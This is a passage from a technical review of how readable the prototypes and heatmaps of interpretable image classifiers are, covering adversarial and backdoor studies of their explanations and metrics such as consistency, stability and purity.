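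The importance scores can't be checked directly because there is no independent record of what a prototype responds to. The five changes also overlap, since a filter that removes texture can soften a shape's outline. The test covers only the properties the researchers chose to vary. For example, it does not separate the bird from its background, though replacing the background would be a natural addition.

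### Matches that look wrong to people

For the pictures to explain the scores, patches that a network treats as similar should look similar to people, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet can violate both conditions.

In their first experiment, they started with a correctly classified photograph of a bird in which a prototype of a head matched the bird's head. They then altered the pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels to raise the prototype's score on the stomach and lower it on the head. The change was invisible to people and the predicted species stayed the same, but the heatmap's hot spot moved to the stomach.

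To measure how often this works, the researchers attacked 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five highest-scoring prototypes moved to a chosen wrong place. They then repeated the test with adversarially trained networks. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Successful attacks, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-34 | Successful attacks, ResNet-34 |
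|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the attacks but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The attacks show that a patch can score high while looking nothing like the prototype. Their success rates don't measure how often heatmaps go wrong on ordinary photographs, because adversarial noise does not arise by chance.

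The second experiment used a more realistic disturbance, similar to what can arise when a dataset combines images from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as low-quality JPEG files. People barely notice the compression, but the networks learned to rely on it. When the researchers tested the networks on the original photographs, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest.

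To fix this, they trained new networks on photographs of all species and compressed each photograph with a probability of 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both sets of networks. In the compressed test set, only the photographs of the chosen species are compressed.

| Compression in training | Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the species | compressed | 80.2 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
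| Half of the species | original | 44.8 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Random, all species | compressed | 74.7 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Random, all species | original | 76.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of species whose training images were compressed, so those species account for the whole drop. For ResNet-18, a drop of 35 points overall means a drop of roughly 70 points on those species. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, which probably also explains why their accuracy on the compressed test set was higher than that of the standard networks.

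Random compression nearly closed the gap. On the original photographs, performance was at most two points lower than with standard training. The scores became much steadier, though Hoffmann and colleagues note that the problem did not disappear completely. The remedy also works only against a disturbance that the developers already suspect.

A training patch can't show this dependence, because a person looking at it sees a bird's head and not the compression. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this less serious for birds, where people easily notice absurd matches, than for medical images, where doctors might want to learn about a disease from the patterns a network has found. Both experiments used ProtoPNet, but the ImageNet CBC compares features from a similar extractor, so it could have the same kind of dependence without its crops showing it.

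### Identifying birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the pictures used to show prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its extractor, and changed its projection step so that the prototypes took on the features of patches from car photographs. The resulting model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, although its explanations compared birds with parts of cars. Saralajew and colleagues list 85.8% for an ordinary ProtoViT on birds, so the car prototypes seem to have lowered accuracy only slightly.

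The projection guarantee still holds in this model, since each prototype has exactly the features of the patch shown. An exact match and high accuracy are therefore not enough to make the picture meaningful. The attack probably works partly because Baniecki and Biecek searched for the car patches closest to the prototypes in feature space. If those patches are close enough, the similarity scores hardly change.

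The attack required full access to the model and a deliberate choice of unsuitable photographs, so it isn't evidence that ordinary bird prototypes are arbitrary. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such a manipulation can be hard to spot when a display contains only small patches, and that people tend to see the resemblance they expect, although anyone would notice a car door in an explanation of a sparrow. They also planted backdoors in a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions. A hidden trigger in the image changed the prediction from benign to malignant, while the explanation concealed the trigger.

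### Are these models interpretable by design?

Such models are called interpretable by design because their similarity scores are part of the computation that produces the answer. Chen and colleagues add that ProtoPNet provides a reason for highlighting a region, namely its similarity to a known example, whereas an ordinary attention map shows only where the network responded.

Saralajew and colleagues object that it remains unclear why two patches are close in feature space. Hoffmann and colleagues make the same objection from the reader's perspective. Telling someone that two birds look alike helps only if both people see the likeness for the same reason. If the network matches patches for a different reason, the reader would have to understand the features themselves, which are as opaque as those of any other deep network.

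The two sides mostly disagree about how much an explanation has to cover. The statement "this region is similar to that example" is true of ProtoPNet's computation, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how the two are similar. Readers can guess wrong, as the red feet and compressed photographs show. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they present their results as a call for caution.

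Saralajew and colleagues concede similar problems with their own CBC on photographs. When a rectangular patch contains both bird and background, they often can't tell whether the network used the bird or the background. They also can't explain why one component counts for more than another. In their fish crow example, the component they could not interpret contributed the most.

They point out that relying on many components makes the prediction more stable. This is a good defence of the prediction, but it doesn't make the explanation clearer, because the reader still can't say what the strongest piece of evidence was.

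Their own term, "partially interpretable", therefore seems more accurate than "interpretable by design". Even the inspectable part can be too large to follow. To check one class score in the ImageNet CBC, a reader would have to go through 5,000 components, more than half of which contribute mainly by being absent.

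## How has the readability of components and heatmaps been tested?

Most tests compare heatmaps with marks that people have already made on the photographs, such as a point on every beak. A program can then score thousands of components without anyone looking at them. In other tests, researchers use artificial images with known parts or ask people directly. Researchers have mainly tested prototypical-part networks, so most results are about prototypes.

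### Consistency across photographs

If a prototype represents a beak, its heatmap should be hottest on the beak in every photograph that shows one. Huang, Xue and colleagues turned this idea into a consistency score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). The score requires photographs with labelled parts, such as those in the CUB bird dataset, which has point labels for 15 body parts.

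For each photograph, a program enlarges the prototype's map, places a box of fixed size around the hottest pixel and checks which labelled points are inside. Let $o_i(x)$ be 1 if part $i$ is in the box on photograph $x$, and 0 otherwise. The program averages this over $I$, the test photographs of the prototype's own species:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I} o_i(x).$$

A prototype counts as consistent if its largest $a_i$ reaches a threshold $\mu$. The network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent.

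Suppose a prototype has ten test photographs, and its boxes contain the following parts.

| Part | Photographs with the part in the box | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 0.8 |
| Eye | 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0.6 |
| Throat | 4, 6 | 0.2 |
| Wing | 8 | 0.1 |

The largest share is 0.8, so the prototype passes at a threshold of $\mu = 0.8$ and fails at $\mu = 0.9$. Such close results depend heavily on chance. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so a prototype that hits the beak 80% of the time in the long run would pass the 0.8 threshold about half the time.

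The result also depends on the size of the box. The eye is close to the beak, so a slightly larger box might contain both in every photograph except the eighth. Both shares would then be 0.9, and the prototype would pass more easily even though it would be less clear which part it represents. With a box as large as the bird, almost any prototype that lands on the bird would pass. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) criticise these tests because the dataset marks each part with only a point, so researchers have to guess the part's extent with a fixed box.

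People can still misread a consistent prototype, because the score measures only where it matches. The prototype that responded to red feet could score perfectly on "foot" even though the foot's shape hardly affected its response. A low score may also reflect a fault in the heatmap rather than the prototype, since enlarging a map can put a hot spot in the wrong place, as the pixel-masking tests showed.

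Huang and colleagues concluded that existing part-prototype networks were not interpretable enough. They blamed this partly on ProtoPNet letting a prototype count against other species. In their example, a prototype of the chipping sparrow tends to match the wing, but training also pushes it not to match the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow. Their model uses each prototype only for its own species. They also train the deep feature map to keep the spatial pattern of an earlier layer, where cells depend on smaller areas of the image.

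A network can score well even if it was trained without prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* splits up the weights of an ordinary trained classifier. With only three prototypes per class, it reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above those of earlier prototype models on four feature extractors.

### Stability under noise

The stability score of Huang and colleagues uses the same boxes. It measures how often a box contains exactly the same parts before and after someone adds noise $\xi$ to the photograph:

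$$\text{stability of one prototype} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\mathbb{1}\{o(x) = o(x+\xi)\}.$$

The expression in braces equals 1 if the two lists of parts are identical and 0 otherwise. The network's score is the average over all prototypes. The noise can be random or adversarial, meaning that a search has chosen it to disturb the prototype's map.

In the invented example, suppose the noise changes three boxes. The fourth no longer includes the throat but still includes the beak, the fifth now includes the beak, and the eighth moves from the wing to the tail. The stability is 7/10 = 0.7. The first two changes may be shifts of only a few pixels, but they lower the score as much as the move from wing to tail.

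A useless prototype can also have high stability. If its map is always hottest on the sky in one corner, the box contains no labelled part before or after the noise is added. Both lists of parts are then empty, so they match and the prototype gets a perfect score.

A stability score is meaningful only when reported with the type and strength of the noise. A heatmap that is stable under random noise may still shift under an adversarial attack like the one by Hoffmann and colleagues.

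### Purity of the best matches

PIP-Net's developers use a measure called purity. Elhadri and colleagues quote its definition as the fraction of a prototype's image patches that overlap with the same labelled part. Researchers usually calculate it from the ten highest-scoring patches. If these patches came from the ten photographs in the example, the purity would be 0.8, because eight contain the beak.

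Purity has no pass threshold, so a prototype at 0.79 scores almost the same as one at 0.80. It also suits prototypes shared by several classes, because the patches can come from any class.

The following purities for CUB come from Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*.

| Model | Extractor | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-50 | 0.43 |
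| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 0.63 |

With ConvNeXt-tiny, PIP-Net's purity rises to 0.92. The extractor therefore makes a larger difference to PIP-Net's purity than switching from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net does.

Purity is measured only on a prototype's best matches, so a prototype whose top ten patches all show beaks may still respond moderately to feet and twigs. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net did notably worse when they checked its parts over the whole test set instead of the top ten training patches, though they also used a different formula.

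### Distinctiveness and coverage

Ten prototypes that all land on the head can each be perfectly consistent but together describe only the head. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, therefore introduced a distinctiveness score that needs no labelled parts. For each photograph, they place a box around the hottest point of each prototype of the correct class. For each pair of boxes, they divide the area the boxes share by the total area the pair covers. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average of these ratios.

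Distinctiveness depends on the box size, even when the heatmaps are the same. If two hot spots are 28 pixels apart horizontally, boxes 28 pixels wide don't overlap, and the pair's distinctiveness is 1. It falls to 0.67 with boxes 56 pixels wide and 0.40 with boxes 112 pixels wide.

Prototypes scattered over the background would also be distinct, so Zhu and colleagues add a comprehensiveness score, which requires an outline of the object. They rescale each prototype's map to the range 0 to 1, keep the area above a threshold and combine these areas. The score is the overlap between the combined area and the object.

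Comprehensiveness penalises background but doesn't require separate parts, so a single prototype that covers the whole bird could score 1. Because of the rescaling, a prototype that the model barely detects can also add to the coverage.

### Results with a vision transformer

Zhu and colleagues built a model whose prototypes are averages of DINOv2 image features. They remove the background, sort the remaining patches of each species into equally large groups and average each group to get a prototype. They then keep the prototypes fixed and train a few layers added to the feature extractor. This training includes a loss that pulls each patch towards its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of its species.

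They compared this model with five others on CUB, all using the same DINOv2 extractor and five prototypes per species. The table gives the results as percentages. Deformable ProtoPNet is a variant whose prototypes are made of several pieces that can shift relative to each other.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
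| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| Model by Huang and colleagues | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

The new model has the highest stability, distinctiveness and accuracy, but the model by Huang and colleagues is slightly more consistent. Deformable ProtoPNet has the second-highest stability even though fewer than 3% of its prototypes are consistent. ProtoPNet has a similar gap between stability and consistency, and in the published examples its hottest areas are mostly outside the bird. Empty boxes could therefore account for much of its stability.

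Huang and colleagues reported that consistency and stability rise with accuracy. The more consistent models in this table are also more accurate, but accuracy varies by less than three points while consistency ranges from 1.3% to 67.8%. One could not tell from ProtoPNet's 88% accuracy that almost none of its prototypes stay on one part.

Zhu and colleagues also removed elements of their own model one at a time.

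| Version | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 66.4 | 83.0 | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Without the rules for forming groups | 4.1 | 75.5 | 49.5 | 9.3 |
| Without removing the background | 28.4 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Without the second training stage | 63.7 | 83.4 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| Second stage without the loss for patches | 55.6 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

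The complete model's distinctiveness is higher here (96.7%) than in the first table (94.5%). A different box size could explain that, but not the small difference in accuracy.

The version without the grouping rules is nearly useless as a classifier, yet its stability is 75.5%. Without background removal, distinctiveness stays above 92%, but consistency falls by more than half. High stability or distinctiveness is therefore good evidence of readable parts only if consistency is also high.

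The version without further training already reaches 63.7% consistency, so most of the consistency comes from DINOv2's features and the grouping. Training the added layers for accuracy alone raises accuracy by almost 13 points but lowers consistency by 8. Adding the loss for patches restores consistency without reducing accuracy, so the two goals don't conflict in this model.

### Overlap with the object and a comparison of three models

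Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with 22 measures and used outlines of the birds to calculate how much of a heatmap lies on the background. They used PRP instead of enlarged maps, kept the hottest 5% of each map and considered only the five highest-scoring prototypes per photograph.

If $v$ is the highlighted area and $m$ is the area of the object, their two main overlap measures are

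$$\text{object overlap} = \frac{|v \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad \text{background overlap} = 1 - \frac{|v \cap m|}{|v|}.$$

Low background overlap means the heatmap is mostly on the bird. ProtoPNet did best on this measure and ProtoPool did worst. But a prototype can easily have low overlap without representing a readable part, because it can land on a different part of the bird each time and still avoid the background.

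Schlinge and colleagues treat low object overlap as a sign that a prototype responds to a part instead of the whole bird. On average, the highlighted area covered about a tenth of the bird, but this is largely because only 5% of the image is highlighted. If the bird fills half the photograph, the highlighted area can cover at most 10% of the bird, even when the original map has high values across the whole bird.

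They also compared average heat on the object with average heat on the background. All the models had nearly identical values. The researchers think this is probably because they had already removed all but the hottest pixels.

Their version of consistency was low for all three models, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. These values can't be compared with those of Huang and colleagues, because the formula averages the frequencies of the parts instead of checking whether the most frequent part reaches a threshold. If the average includes parts that the prototype never hits, even a perfectly consistent prototype can score low. A prototype that always lands on the beak alone would score 1/15, or about 7%, while a box that always contains every part would score 100%.

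The part and outline tests used only CUB, because the other three datasets don't have the necessary labels. The table gives the accuracy on all four datasets in per cent. NICO contains animals in varied surroundings. The task for AWA2 is to name an animal's visible attributes, such as stripes. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than 10% of the highest score in the photograph.

| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | AWA2 | Active prototypes per bird photograph |
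|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 43.9 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 | 46.3 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 85.8 | 91.4 | 62.4 | 68 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on every dataset, and its maps varied least when the researchers slightly changed the colours, blurred and compressed the images, and added noise. PIP-Net is trained to match differently coloured versions of the same patch, which gave it an advantage in this test. Its prototypes also peaked in clearly separate places. The softmax encourages this by making prototypes compete for each cell, so separate peaks don't prove that the prototypes detect separate parts.

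Too many active prototypes also make an explanation hard to read, because nobody can inspect 1,348 heatmaps for one bird, however good each one is. Removing ProtoPNet's suspected background prototypes only reduced the number to 1,262, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and left the background overlap nearly unchanged.

Schlinge and colleagues also looked at example pictures. They could often guess a prototype's meaning from a single photograph, but the closest training patch frequently suggested a different meaning. This happened with all three models, including PIP-Net.

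The ranking might change with other settings. All three models used ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 grid, although PIP-Net's developers used a 28 by 28 grid. Accuracy on birds and cars was roughly 5 to 10 points lower than originally reported.

### Artificial images with known parts

Photographs rarely come with exact part outlines, so researchers also run tests on generated images. FunnyBirds, introduced by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth in 2023, contains 50 classes of computer-generated birds assembled from 26 parts. Every part has an exact outline, so researchers can check whether a hot spot is on the wing without guessing the wing's size. They can also generate the same bird without its wing, which avoids the false results that blackening the wing in a photograph can cause.

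The FunnyBirds tests measure whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, whether it includes everything the model used and whether it picks out the parts that distinguish one class from another. The original benchmark covered 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, but ProtoPNet was the only prototypical-part network among them. Turbé and colleagues extended it to other prototype models and adapted the consistency and stability metrics to the five kinds of part: beak, eye, foot, tail and wing.

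Michalski and colleagues used the outlines to calculate a stricter version of purity. They took a prototype's ten best patches, counted the different combinations of parts in them, $k$, and gave the prototype a score of $1/k$. A prototype whose patches all show only a red wing scores 1. If some patches show a red wing with a leg and the others show only a leg, the prototype scores 0.5. The score does not depend on how common each combination is, so a single odd patch among ten lowers it as much as an even split.

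The parts in FunnyBirds are clearly separate and don't resemble each other, so the dataset is useful for finding errors but is also an easy test to pass. A prototype that is consistent on FunnyBirds may still confuse a throat with a breast on a real bird.

In *ProteinPNet*, McConnell, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet to images of tumour tissue and tested it on artificial images with parts they had planted. They scattered small graphs of three connected points over blank images and added one special graph to each of two classes. The heatmap of a readable prototype should highlight the special graph of its class.

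The model was 100% accurate in every run, and its maps always showed the exact location of the special graph for at least one class. But in one run, the other prototype detected white space, which the model used as evidence that a special graph was missing. This works perfectly with two classes because an image without one special graph must contain the other.

The heatmap correctly shows that the component matched the white space, but it is misleading if read as a picture of a part. Both classes contain white space, so the features of those cells presumably also reflected what was elsewhere in the image. The 100% accuracy did not reveal this problem, and the researchers could recognise it only because they knew what they had put in the images.

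They also tested whether the choice of prototypes matters on real images of two kinds of lung cancer. The model was 80.7% accurate with learned prototypes, and 74.5% accurate when they kept the trained extractor but replaced the prototypes with random patches. Always guessing the more common cancer would be 60.5% accurate. The learned prototypes contain useful information, but the model keeps most of its improvement over guessing even with random patches.

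### Studies with people

People can judge whether a component has a clear meaning or whether a match looks right, or they can guess what the model will predict. A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

HIVE, a method that Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2022, includes having people judge how similar the matched patches are. According to Elhadri and colleagues, it revealed a clear gap between people's judgements of similarity and the scores of prototype models. In one example, ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that a person might not find similar at all. Citing HIVE and another study, Schlinge and colleagues write that confirmation bias and subjective understanding make it hard for people to predict the model's answer correctly.

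Huang and colleagues developed their automatic scores partly because HIVE needs many human judgements and its results are subjective. But an automatic score can only check a condition that should make a person more likely to understand a prototype, such as whether the prototype falls on one labelled part, and can't establish that the person does understand it.

Michalski and colleagues asked people to judge components. Their method, YoursProtoP, splits a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two concepts, such as a head and a wing, by training two copies of it on different groups of patches. The extractor stays unchanged.

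YoursProtoP was tested with 54 people recruited online, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw ten prototypes and decided whether each was inconsistent. If it was, they labelled its patches as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP then split the prototype according to these labels, and the person judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the original.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between people on labels | Average time |
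|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

For the first column, the researchers chose the ten most suspicious prototypes with a program that looks for separate clusters among the best patches. People mostly agreed with the program's choice, but this doesn't mean that 90% of all of PIP-Net's bird prototypes are inconsistent.

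The second column is also less conclusive than it looks, because participants may have been inclined to approve of new prototypes that followed how they had just sorted the patches. A comparison with a random split would have shown how much of the approval came from the method. The low agreement on pets may mean, as the researchers suggest, that some prototypes mixed more than two ideas.

A check on birds supports the improvement. When the program chose the groups without human help, the average purity of the ten prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the researchers split more prototypes.

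This study supports the claim that splitting makes components easier to name. It doesn't test whether people then understand the model's decisions better, because nobody in it judged whether a heatmap marked the right place in a new photograph or tried to predict the model's answer.

### Applying the tests to a CBC

Scores for ProtoPNet or PIP-Net are a poor guide to a CBC, whose components work differently. Huang and colleagues measure a prototype's consistency by averaging over photographs of its own species, but a CBC component belongs to no class. Averaging over all photographs would be misleading, because every map has a hottest cell. When the component is absent, the box would land on an arbitrary place and count as a miss.

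One solution would be to include only images in which the component's detection probability is high. A separate test would have to check that the probability is low when the part is missing, since a CBC often uses a part's absence as evidence. FunnyBirds suits both tests because its images can include or leave out any part. Purity needs fewer changes, at least for the CBC for photographs, which already illustrates each component with its ten best patches.

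MNIST has no part labels, so testing the digit models against labeled parts would require new data. Researchers could assemble digits from known strokes, as McConnell and colleagues did with their graphs, and record each stroke's position. They could then check whether a component that looks like a crossbar has high heatmap values on the crossbars of European sevens and low values on American sevens.
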